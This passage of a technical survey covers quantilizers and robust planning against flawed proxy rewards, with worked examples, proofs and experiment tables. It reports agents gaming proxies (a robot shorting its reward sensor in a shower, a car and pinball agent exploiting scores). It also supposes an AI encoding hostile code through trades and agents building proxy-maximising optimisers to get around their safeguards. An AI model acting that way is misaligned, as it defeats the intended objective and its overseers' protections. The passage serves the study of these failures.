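Christiano objects on practical grounds that there seems to be no efficient general way to sample from the set a quantilizer needs, or to play well against every possible cost function. We also can't train a model to do this in the usual way, because we don't have access to the true objective. He suggests restricting the adversary to cost functions that are efficient to compute and that a learning algorithm could find. Designers could then train the cost function and the agent against each other, for example by gradient descent.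 He considers this a sensible adjustment to ordinary apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns from demonstrations.

The reply describes another game, for cases where q is too small for sampling to be practical. One system acts, and a second system bets, at fixed odds, that the action came from the first system rather than the base distribution. Suppose both sources are equally likely, and the bettor wins 1 if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. Betting on an action x is then profitable exactly when p(x) is more than 5 times γ(x). If a perfect bettor can never profit, the agent's ratio p(x)/γ(x) is at most 5 for every action, which is the quantilizer's cap for q = 0.2. A real bettor would catch only the violations it could learn to recognise, and Christiano replied that this amounts to the same restriction on cost functions.

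The restriction could greatly change what the agent may do. In the earlier case where D is a hundred slightly different actions, always choosing one version guarantees about −1,980 against Taylor's adversary. If the adversary can't tell the versions apart, it must give them all the same error, so only their combined base probability of 0.05 matters. Always choosing one version then guarantees about 0, as always taking D did when it was a single action. The best mixture of C and D still guarantees 4.5, even if the agent always uses the same version of D.

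The agent no longer has to randomise over details that make no difference, and it could search directly for a good version of D instead of waiting to draw one. But it has no protection if one version is disastrous for a reason too subtle for the learned cost function to detect. A strong search may well find that version, because a flaw that raises its proxy score ranks it above the other ninety-nine.

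## Sequences of actions

So far the agent has made only one choice. An agent that faces many decisions could quantilize each one separately or treat the whole sequence as one action and quantilize once. The two methods give different guarantees, because actions that are harmless one at a time can be harmful in combination.

### Two independent games

In a simple example Taylor gave in 2015, an agent plays two unrelated games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that amount. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 1/8.

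If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it draws each number between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the pair, it draws from the top eighth of all pairs ranked by their total, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

Now suppose that the only harmful pairs are those in which both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. The agent that chooses separately produces one every time, so its expected hidden cost is 64 times the base distribution's. The agent that chooses jointly produces one an eighth of the time, so its expected hidden cost is 8 times the base distribution's. No other hidden cost could make this factor larger, because the agent that chooses jointly makes no set of pairs more than 8 times as likely as the base distribution does.

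The table gives the guaranteed values if k limits the average error on a pair's total.

| Method | Expected proxy score | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value at k = 0.001 | At k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, q = 1/8 | 1.875 | 64 | 1.811 | 1.235 |
| Jointly, q = 1/8 | 1.667 | 8 | 1.659 | 1.587 |
| Jointly, q = 1/64 | 1.882 | 64 | 1.818 | 1.242 |

Choosing separately scores well when the proxy is very accurate, but a joint quantilizer with the same largest ratio always does slightly better.

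The joint quantilizer can still name its numbers one at a time. It draws the first from between 0.5 and 1, favouring higher numbers, and then draws the second uniformly from those that bring the total to at least 1.5. If the first number is 0.6, the second must be at least 0.9, but if the first is 0.95, the second can be as low as 0.55. The second draw depends on the first even though the games are independent.

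Quantilizing each of n games separately can multiply the hidden cost by (1/q)^n. For ten games at q = 1/8, that factor is more than a billion. To keep the overall factor at 8, the agent would have to draw each number from the top 81 per cent, which is close to copying the base distribution.

Joint quantilizing keeps the factor at 8 for any number of games, which protects against every possible harmful combination, but the agent gives up more of the possible gain as the number of games grows. The total of 100 random numbers is rarely far from 50, and the top eighth of such totals average only about 55. A joint quantilizer with q = 1/8 therefore gains about 0.55 per game, compared with 0.94 for separate quantilizing.

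### Assuming that costs add up

Taylor considered a way to avoid this price. Suppose the hidden cost of a pair is always the cost of the first action plus the cost of the second, with no extra cost for the combination. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, then

E_p[c₁ + c₂] = E_p[c₁] + E_p[c₂] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c₁] + (1/q) · E_γ[c₂] = (1/q) · E_γ[c₁ + c₂].

The factor is again 1/q, and the same argument works for any number of games. In 100 games, the agent can gain 0.94 per game while its expected hidden cost is at most 8 times that of the base distribution.

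But Taylor also described a case in which this assumption fails badly. An AI system decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and the base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI chooses its trades so that the file contains the source code of a hostile AI, which the computer then runs.

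No single trade does any harm. Random trading, the base distribution, would make each of these trades with probability 0.5, so the probability ratio for each one is 2. But it would produce this exact sequence with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000, so the ratio for the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000. The ratio of 2 per trade would guarantee that the system is at most twice as harmful as random trading only if the harm of the sequence were the sum of the harms of its trades.

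Taylor pointed out that an agent that quantilized each trade independently wouldn't write the program. The example shows only that the additive bound also allows an agent that would. She thought independent quantilizing was usually safe, and left open whether an intermediate condition could allow independent quantilizing while ruling out the hostile program.

### Quantilizing where the agent spends its time

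In Taylor's games, the first choice doesn't affect what the agent can do next. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) removes this restriction. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy extended Taylor's problem to MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and called its solution a *quantilal policy*.

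A base policy replaces the base distribution, and could describe how a person would act in each state. Kosoy assumes that the true reward in a state is the proxy reward minus a hidden cost, which is never negative and depends only on the state. Costs then add up over time, as in Taylor's additive case. The budget k limits the average cost under the base policy, with earlier steps usually counting for more.

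To calculate that average, we need to know how often a policy visits each state. The *occupancy measure* d_π(z) is the probability of finding the agent in state z at a randomly chosen time, if it follows policy π. (Other authors count visits to each pair of a state and an action.) Once we have the occupancy measure, the order of events no longer matters. The agent's expected reward is an average over d_π, the budget is an average over the base policy's occupancy d_γ, and the earlier argument about how the adversary spends its budget gives

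V(π) = Σ d_π(z) · g(z) − k · max over z of d_π(z)/d_γ(z).

The formula is the same as for a single action, except that visit frequencies replace action probabilities. The agent therefore has no guarantee if it ever visits a state that the base policy never reaches.

An agent choosing a single action can choose any distribution over actions, but over a sequence it is limited to the distributions over states that it can produce by moving from one state to another. Suppose a robot works in two-step episodes. It can stay at home for both steps, where the proxy reward is 1 per step, or it can spend the first step on a road, with a reward of −2, and the second at a market, with a reward of 10. The base policy takes the road in one episode in ten, so its occupancy is 0.9 for home, 0.05 for the road and 0.05 for the market.

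With k = 0.2, an agent that could choose its states freely would always be at the market and guarantee 10 − 0.2/0.05 = 6. The robot, however, must spend as much time on the road as at the market. If it always goes, it averages 4 and its largest ratio is 0.5/0.05 = 10, so it guarantees 4 − 2 = 2. That is better than copying the base policy, which guarantees 1.1, or always staying at home, which guarantees about 0.78. But the best policy is no longer a draw from the top fraction of a ranking, because it visits the worst state as well as the best one. Kosoy gives no equally simple description of the quantilal policy.

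Kosoy proves that if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, some quantilal policy uses the same action probabilities every time it returns to a state. In ordinary MDPs, the agent also doesn't need to randomise, and one policy is best from every starting state. A quantilal policy may need to randomise, and it may depend on the starting state because that state affects the occupancy ratios.

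Kosoy's first algorithm found a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An exact solution also takes only polynomial time, as Kosoy (2018) shows in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*. The method is a linear program whose unknowns are V and the frequency with which the agent takes each action in each state. The program maximises V under these conditions:

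- The frequencies are at least 0 and add up to 1.
- They match the starting state and the transition probabilities, so that some policy could produce them.
- They are 0 in any state that the base policy never visits.
- For every other state z, V is at most the expected proxy reward minus k · d_π(z)/d_γ(z).

Each inequality of the last kind covers an adversary that puts all the allowed error on one state. Every other way to distribute the error is a mixture of these, or uses less of it, so no further inequalities are needed. The agent recovers the policy by dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total frequency of that state.

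This makes quantilizing over time about as hard as ordinary planning, but only for harms that belong to a single state. In the share-trading example, we could make the contents of the file part of the state. A file containing the finished program would then be a state that the base policy almost never reaches, and the penalty would keep the agent away from it. But the number of possible files doubles every minute, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states soon becomes too slow to use. The designers still have to decide in advance which combinations of actions could be dangerous.

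The agent must also know the transition probabilities. Kosoy planned to extend the work to agents that have to learn them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) later studied a related problem, in which the agent knows how outcomes translate into reward but not how its environment behaves. Each of the agent's models gives a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary may pick a different distribution from the set each time, even in response to what the agent has done.

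They compare the agent's performance with the highest value it could have guaranteed if it had known the right model. For MDPs with few states, they prove that the average shortfall per episode shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes make it 10 times smaller. An earlier bound used the cube root, which would make it less than 5 times smaller. They don't have an efficient algorithm that achieves the square-root rate. Their setting also differs from Taylor's, where the agent is uncertain about the objective rather than the model.

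### Robust planning with uncertain rewards

Robust control researchers have studied almost the same problem under the name *reward-robust MDPs*. The agent knows how the environment behaves, but knows only that the reward function is within a certain distance of a reference reward, and it plans for the worst case.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, measure this distance over the whole table of states and actions at once, using the norms from the ball theorem but without a base distribution. They prove that a policy's worst-case return is its return under the reference reward minus

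α · ‖d_π‖,

where α is the size of the error budget and ‖d_π‖ is the matching norm of the policy's visit frequencies. The norm is larger when the agent concentrates on a few states and actions, so a robust agent spreads its visits out.

The adversary's attack depends on which norm bounds the error. If the bound limits the sum of the errors, the adversary puts all the error on the state-action pair that the agent visits most. If it limits the root of the summed squares, the adversary lowers each reward in proportion to how often the agent collects it. If it limits only the largest error, the adversary lowers all rewards by the same amount, which gives the agent no reason to change its policy.

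Without a base distribution, this penalty does not depend on what is normal. A robot that stays at home all day gets a high penalty, even if people do the same. Gadot and colleagues show in an appendix that weighted norms work too. If we use the base policy's visit frequencies as the weights and limit the weighted sum of the errors, their formula becomes Kosoy's, except that it counts visits to state-action pairs.

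How the agent can plan depends on whether the adversary has one budget for everything or a separate budget for each state. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that with separate budgets, the worst case is equivalent to a penalty on how the policy spreads its choices within each state. The agent can then use the standard planning method, *Bellman recursion*, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

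With one shared budget, this method gives the wrong answer. Gadot and colleagues prove that the worst-case version of the recursion solves a different problem, in which the adversary can do as much harm as it can in every state at once. In the earlier example with a familiar and an unfamiliar situation, the best agent acted one time in five in the unfamiliar situation and guaranteed 4. An agent that planned as though the adversary could spend the entire budget in each situation would never act in the unfamiliar one and would guarantee only 3.

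An agent that quantilizes each step separately may therefore take far too much risk if combinations of actions can cause harm. An agent that recalculates the worst case separately in each state may be far too cautious if the states share one error budget.

Gadot and colleagues instead improve the policy gradually, estimating how often it visits each state as they go. They prove that this converges to the best robust policy when the exponent of the norm is strictly between 1 and infinity. Their proof doesn't cover Taylor's error measure, where the exponent is 1, because the penalty then depends on a maximum and can change direction abruptly. Kosoy's linear program handles this case, but it has to list every state. In a test on small MDPs with correlated random errors in the rewards, the shared budget did better than separate budgets in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

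### When a few rewards are completely wrong

Another way to limit the proxy's error is to limit how many states have a wrong reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees a reward in each state that may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

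They first prove that some assumption about the errors is necessary. Rewards range from 0 to 1. For any possible set of true rewards, imagine a second world where each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, and the sensor errors make the agent see the same rewards as before. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. No agent's worst-case regret can therefore be less than half that of the worst possible agent. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse.

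They therefore assume that at most m of the N states have corrupt rewards, but don't limit how wrong these rewards can be within the range from 0 to 1. They rejected the assumption that every error is small, because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward may be 0.

In the simplest version, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common: at least half the states have a reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth have a reward of at least 0.9, and so on. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify, and at most m of them are corrupt. If the corrupt ones are worth 0 and the rest are worth only δ, the agent's average regret per step is at most

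1 − δ · [1 − m/((1 − δ)N)].

With a higher δ, the good states have higher reward but there are fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. The best choice is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². This bound is about 0.06 if 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt and 0.19 if 1 per cent are. Everitt and colleagues prove that agents which maximise expected reward can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions, even if they use Bayesian reasoning to correct for the corruption.

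Taylor's framework covers this case. No error can exceed 1, so if a fraction m/N of the states are corrupt, the average error over a uniform draw of states is at most m/N, which serves as the error budget. If the observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation for the threshold becomes (1 − τ)²/2 = m/N, so τ = 1 − √(2m/N). With 0.1 per cent corruption, this guarantees about 0.955, or a regret of at most 0.045. The bound of 0.06 is looser because it assigns every uncorrupted state a reward of only δ, when most have more.

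An agent usually can't collect a high reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues explain why choosing at random among the high-scoring ones can fail. If there are a thousand ways to reach the shower, a thousand policies will score well because of the same false reward, and the agent will probably pick one of them. In Taylor's terms, the problem is the base distribution. If it gives every policy equal weight, visits to the shower are common, so the average error is large to begin with and no small k is correct.

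Their solution is to have the agent look for policies whose rewards come mainly from non-overlapping sets of states. The agent is more likely to follow a policy that gets reward from more states, since such a policy is less likely to depend entirely on corrupt ones. The bound has the same form as before, but it is much weaker if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards. The method also requires the agent to evaluate every possible policy, so they present it as theory only. In their small gridworld trials, the simpler agent did better when there were more good places to choose from.

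### Would the agent keep its own rule?

An agent that acts over time may be able to change itself. Diffractor notes that if an agent with an ordinary objective randomised between options of unequal value, it would have an incentive to rewrite itself to stop randomising.

Taylor's agent randomises for a different reason, but in the four-action example it would no longer have any reason to act if it recalculated after the draw with a fresh budget.

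Diffractor proves that a different way of updating avoids this problem. After seeing some history, the agent scores each possible true objective by adding two terms. The first is the value, under that objective, of what the agent does from here, multiplied by the probability of reaching this point. The second is the value, under the same objective, of what the agent would have done in all the other branches. The agent then takes the worst case over these totals.

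Suppose k = 1 and the agent has drawn D. In the other branch, which had probability 0.75, it drew C. If the agent carries on with D, the worst case over both branches is 4.5. If it does nothing, the adversary can move its whole budget to C, making C worth about −0.67, and the worst case becomes 0.75 × (−0.67) = −0.5. Switching to B gives 0, and switching to C gives −0.67. The agent therefore has good reason to carry on with D.

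The theorem holds for any known environment and any history. By the standards the agent had at the start, choosing its later actions with this updated rule is at least as good as choosing them with any other objective, so the agent never has a reason to replace the rule.

But the updated rule depends on things that didn't happen. An objective that does well in the other branches is less likely to be the worst case, so the agent gives it less weight in this one. In the example with two situations, the agent acts one time in five in the unfamiliar situation only because it always acts in the familiar one. If it never acted in the familiar situation, it should never act in the unfamiliar one either. Diffractor calls this dependence undesirable. Because of it, an agent can't work out what to do now without knowing its whole policy, including the parts it will never use.

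Jeremy Gillen, who had worked on his own version of the problem, replied that the theorem leaves out most of the difficulty. He uses a different test of stability, under which an agent with some protection against Goodhart's law should almost never follow a plan that gets around that protection indirectly, for example by building a second agent that simply maximises the proxy. Such plans are attractive for hard tasks because building something that optimises for the goal is often a good way to achieve it.

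Gillen argues that an ordinary quantilizer already passes this test if the bound on the average error holds. Suppose it chooses a complete policy at the start, and some policies build a dangerous optimiser that scores highly on the proxy. Those policies must have a very low base probability, because their error is so large that the average would otherwise exceed k. The quantilizer is then very unlikely to choose one. It can also choose actions one at a time, as long as it draws each from its distribution given the actions so far, as in the two games.

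Gillen thinks the hard part is obtaining the bound. A simple base distribution over policies doesn't clearly separate those that build optimisers from those that don't. Among the highest-scoring policies, he expects those that build optimisers to make up most of the probability, so the average error would be large and a bound with a small k would be false. He also sees a computational difficulty, because a realistic agent has to choose its next few actions without first evaluating every complete policy.

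He does think Diffractor's framework could help with both. Designers could draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and give the adversary more power whenever the agent crosses one. The agent could then recognise that building an optimiser is risky by considering where it would lead, without a base distribution that already makes such plans rare. But if the boundaries apply to what happens in the world, and not just to the agent's own policy, the agent also has an incentive to stop people from crossing them.

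## What experiments have found

Taylor assumes the agent knows its base distribution and its error budget exactly. Agents in experiments have to estimate most of what she assumes, and the results depend heavily on how good those estimates are.

### Quantilizing human demonstrations

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of three simulated tasks from Gym, OpenAI's collection of environments for reinforcement learning. The base distribution came from recordings of people playing. The agents received a proxy reward, and Carey judged them by a different score.

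| Task | Proxy | True score | Recorded episodes | Episodes in the top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | How far right the car is | Minus the number of time steps taken | 901 | 9 |
| Hopper: move a legged robot forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance covered | 3,835 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | 4 |

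Agents trained only to maximise the proxy gamed it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finishing line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded episodes by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. q ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01. For comparison, Carey trained another network to imitate all the episodes (q = 1).

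The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks, but only one, the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but that is true only of the maximisers.

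This is close to the opposite of what the theory predicts. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task of the three in which the proxy never underrates an episode. Carey points out that the agent has only a sample of the base distribution, and that the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. A smaller q raised the proxy score in Mountain Car and Hopper but had no clear effect in Video Pinball, so training on games with higher proxy scores didn't reliably produce play that scored higher on the proxy. The top 1 per cent of 380 games is also only about four games, which is very little to learn from.

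The experiments test a problem similar to Taylor's, but Carey doesn't set a bound k on the average error, and no agent has the option of doing nothing. In Hopper, it also isn't clear what k would mean. The proxy is an angle and the true score adds up time and distance, so the average difference between them depends on the units. To define k, the angle would first have to be converted into points of true score.

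### Proxies that correlate with the truth

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, avoid the problem of units by assuming that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under a base policy. They define r by subtracting each reward's average under that policy, dividing by its standard deviation, and averaging the product of the two results under the same policy.

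Laidlaw and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that designers usually imagine some typical behaviour and choose a reward that works for it. For example, traffic usually flows better when cars go faster, so average speed seems a reasonable proxy for short journeys. They also considered the simpler assumption that the proxy is never wrong by more than a fixed amount, but found that in many realistic cases the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in some states.

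Unlike Taylor's L1 error, correlation ignores constant shifts. If every action in the four-action example were worth 1,000 less than its proxy score, the average error would be 1,000, but the correlation would still be 1. A bound on the correlation can therefore show that an agent does better than the base policy, but not that acting is better than doing nothing.

Correlation is also more sensitive to large errors on rare actions. With k = 1, Taylor's adversary can reduce D's value to 0 and leave the other actions unchanged, which lowers the correlation to about 0.53. Lowering C and D to 4.5 also uses the whole budget, but lowers the correlation only to about 0.81.

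Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any policy that stays where the base policy goes,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both improvements are measured relative to the base policy, in its standard deviations. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which here compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair.

The quantilizer that takes C three-quarters of the time and D otherwise has a proxy improvement of about 1.56 standard deviations and a χ² of 4, so this bound guarantees that it beats copying if r is above about 0.63. Always taking D is guaranteed to beat copying if r is only above about 0.56. Under Taylor's budget of 1, however, always taking D guarantees less than copying. Someone who assumes a correlation of 0.6 will therefore optimise much harder than someone who assumes an L1 error of 1.

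Laidlaw and colleagues developed Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) to maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², an objective suggested by the bound. The algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, and uses that network's output to estimate the ratio of their visit frequencies.

Language models are usually trained with a penalty on changes in the probability of each action. This can fail badly over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks very close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone can almost never guarantee an improvement in true reward.

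They tested the method in five environments:

- In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The proxy rewards speed in place of short journeys, and an agent that maximises it blocks a motorway on-ramp so that the traffic already on the motorway moves faster.
- In the pandemic simulation, it sets the level of lockdown. The proxy omits the political cost.
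- In the glucose simulation, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- In the chatbot task, a small learned reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

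The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, so a small negative number beats a large one.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Maximise the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
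| χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on state-action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | as above |
| Train on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tried |

In every environment, maximising the proxy did much worse than copying, and the χ² penalty on visits did better than copying. In Traffic and Glucose, the χ² penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between copying and training on the true reward. In Pandemic it closed only about 11 per cent, perhaps because the proxy contains no information about political cost. A KL penalty on visits to states did better than the χ² penalty in Pandemic, scoring −10.24.

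These results probably overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the table reports each one at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer can't choose the strength this way without seeing the true reward.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

The ORPO bound is safe but not exact. Liu and colleagues solve the max-min problem itself. Their adversary may choose any reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a fixed average and standard deviation under the base policy, which they call the reference policy. Setting the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 doesn't change which policy is best.

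They find the adversary's best choice with three Lagrange multipliers. With their solutions substituted, the worst-case reward is

r · P − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − m · P)/S, where S = √(χ² − m²).

P is the proxy reward in standard deviations from its reference average, L is the ratio of visit frequencies, and m is the average of P under the agent's policy. The adversary keeps a fraction r of the proxy. It removes reward from whatever the agent does more often than the proxy score would predict, and adds reward to whatever the agent does less often.

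In the four-action example, suppose r = 0.9 and the agent again takes C three-quarters of the time and D otherwise. C has a proxy score of 0.88 standard deviations and D has 3.60. In the worst case, C's true value falls to −0.13, but D's rises to 3.81. Taylor's adversary never has a reason to raise an action's value, but this one has to preserve the correlation. It therefore lowers the value of C, which the agent takes often relative to its modest proxy score, and compensates by adjusting the other actions' values.

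Averaging the worst-case reward over the agent's own behaviour gives the objective that Liu and colleagues maximise:

r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

The exact worst-case improvement over the reference policy is positive if and only if m is positive and m² is greater than (1 − r²) · χ². The ORPO bound is positive under the same condition, so both methods guarantee an improvement for the same policies, but the size of the guaranteed improvement differs. For the quantilizer at r = 0.9, it is about 0.86 standard deviations in the exact worst case and 0.76 under the ORPO bound.

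The formula also implies that any positive correlation can be enough, though this isn't in the paper. If L rises in a straight line with the proxy score, S is 0 and the adversary can't hurt the agent. In the example, this means taking B and C about 34 per cent of the time each and D about 31 per cent. The agent then beats copying by 1.47 × r standard deviations whatever the true reward is. An agent that acts over many steps may have no policy that produces such visit frequencies.

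Liu and colleagues used the same five kinds of environment but set them up somewhat differently, so their returns aren't comparable with those in the previous table. They trained every policy on the proxy alone. Besides ordinary ORPO, they tried a version that trains the ratio-estimating network for longer, because they found that ordinary ORPO leaves this network poorly trained. In Glucose, this increased training time from about 7 hours to 37.

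The worst-case returns below are in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy.

| Environment | Assumed r | ORPO | ORPO with longer-trained ratios | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.84 | not needed | −0.10 |

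The true returns, in each environment's own units, are much closer together.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO with longer-trained ratios | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | not needed | 16.32 |

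The max-min policy has a better worst case than ordinary ORPO in all five environments, though the longer-trained ORPO has a better one in Tomatoes. The max-min policy's true return is lower than ordinary ORPO's in Traffic, Tomatoes and the chatbot task, and higher in the other two. We would expect some loss like this from a policy that guards against the worst case, since the true rewards in these environments are not the worst possible ones.

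A more serious problem is that every figure in the worst-case table is below 0. The reference policy's worst case is exactly 0, because its average reward is fixed at 0 and it has no divergence from itself. By the max-min standard, all of these policies are therefore worse than copying the reference policy. Training didn't find a real solution to the max-min problem, which could never score below 0 because the reference policy was always available.

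Some of the figures are also hard to take literally. By the formula, ORPO's worst case in Pandemic implies a χ² of about 5 × 10¹³. That number comes from exponentiating a network's output on 20 sampled runs, so a few extreme ratios could account for nearly all of it. In the chatbot task, the model supplies the probability of each response, so no second network is needed to estimate the ratios, and the worst cases are small. The general finding that max-min training avoids extreme ratios seems believable, but the exact size of the gap doesn't.

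#### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

As in Taylor's problem, a policy that visits places the reference policy never visits has a worst-case return of minus infinity, so the worst case can't rank such policies. Liu and colleagues therefore leave these visits out of the worst-case return and report separately how often they happen.

In Traffic, ordinary ORPO spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in unseen pairs, the longer-trained version about 0.02 per cent, and the max-min policy none. In these continuous environments, a pair counts as "unseen" if the network gives it an infinite ratio. The network detected no unseen pairs in Pandemic or Glucose, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

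Tomatoes is small enough to count visits directly. A pair counted as unseen if it didn't turn up in 1,000 sampled runs, so some of these pairs may only be rare. The longer-trained ORPO policy visited unseen pairs about 3 times in 100,000, and the max-min policy about once in 100,000. If every unseen pair gets the same low reward, the max-min policy overtakes ORPO only when that reward is below about −13,500 standard deviations. If rewards for unseen pairs have no lower limit, neither policy has any guarantee.

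#### How much depends on r

Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. This is fairer than choosing by true reward, but comparing policies at different values of r partly favors those that face a weaker adversary. When a policy's proxy return is positive, a higher r gives the adversary less freedom. In Traffic, for example, the policy trained at r = 0.3 has a worst-case return of −268 at that r, −2,795 at r = 0.1 and −22 at r = 0.9. Liu and colleagues also used the same score to choose r and to report their final results.

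The other values of r often gave poor results. The appendix gives results for all nine values in Traffic, Pandemic, Glucose and Tomatoes. In 23 of these 36 cases, the max-min policy had a lower true return than the reference policy. ORPO did worse than the reference policy in 21 cases when its penalty was set from the same values of r, although its penalty is normally chosen from a wider range.

In Traffic at r = 0.1, the max-min policy's true return was −1,428, well below the reference policy's −1,004. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low r to overly conservative training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the most conservative choice under their objective is to copy the reference policy, so an overly cautious agent should have scored near −1,004. Poor estimates of the ratios, or a failure to find the best policy, seem more likely causes.

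#### A weaker adversary

Their second method limits the adversary to weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. In Traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Against this adversary, the method guarantees an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations over the reference policy in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. Its true return was close to ORPO's in Traffic, at −675, and the best of all in Pandemic, at −9.90.

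When Liu and colleagues gave the adversary the features of the true reward, such as journey time and political cost, the worst cases were −0.12 and −0.17, compared with −11,900 and −682,000 against the unrestricted adversary. Restricting the adversary made a useful guarantee possible here, but its value depends on the designers' list of what could go wrong, and in Pandemic that list omitted the one thing missing from the proxy.

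The worst-case weights can at least help designers find weak points. For nearly every policy in Traffic, the adversary put most of its weight on the distance between cars, which suggests that designers should look at that part of the reward first.

### Answers chosen by a learned reward

A chatbot that gives one answer to a prompt makes a single choice, so its situation is closer to Taylor's original problem than the simulations are. The reference model serves as the base distribution and the reward model as the proxy.

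Optimising a learned reward too much produces nonsensical text. In the chatbot task that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the χ² penalty did only slightly better than the standard KL penalty, though its results varied less from run to run. The "true" reward in this task was really a better proxy, and they didn't train a policy on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

Liu and colleagues also tested a common alternative, averaging the scores of several reward models trained from different random starting points. With five models, this gave a true reward of 16.12, barely above the reference model's 15.97 and below both ORPO and max-min. The reward models were all built from the same small pretrained model and learned from the same preference data, so they may well have shared many of their errors.

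In earlier work on models such as GPT-3, OpenAI measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model, in *nats* (the unit used with natural logarithms). In settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning usually reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

Best-of-n selection would need an n of around 60,000 to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI found much smaller values useful in WebGPT, a system that answered questions with the help of a web browser. Choosing the best of 4 answers made a significant difference to human preferences, and the best of 64 beat the model trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

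OpenAI estimates how well best-of-n does by drawing one batch of answers, ranking them by proxy score and considering every possible subset of size n. The estimate is the average true score of each subset's highest-ranked answer. The same batch works for many values of n, so the method takes little compute.

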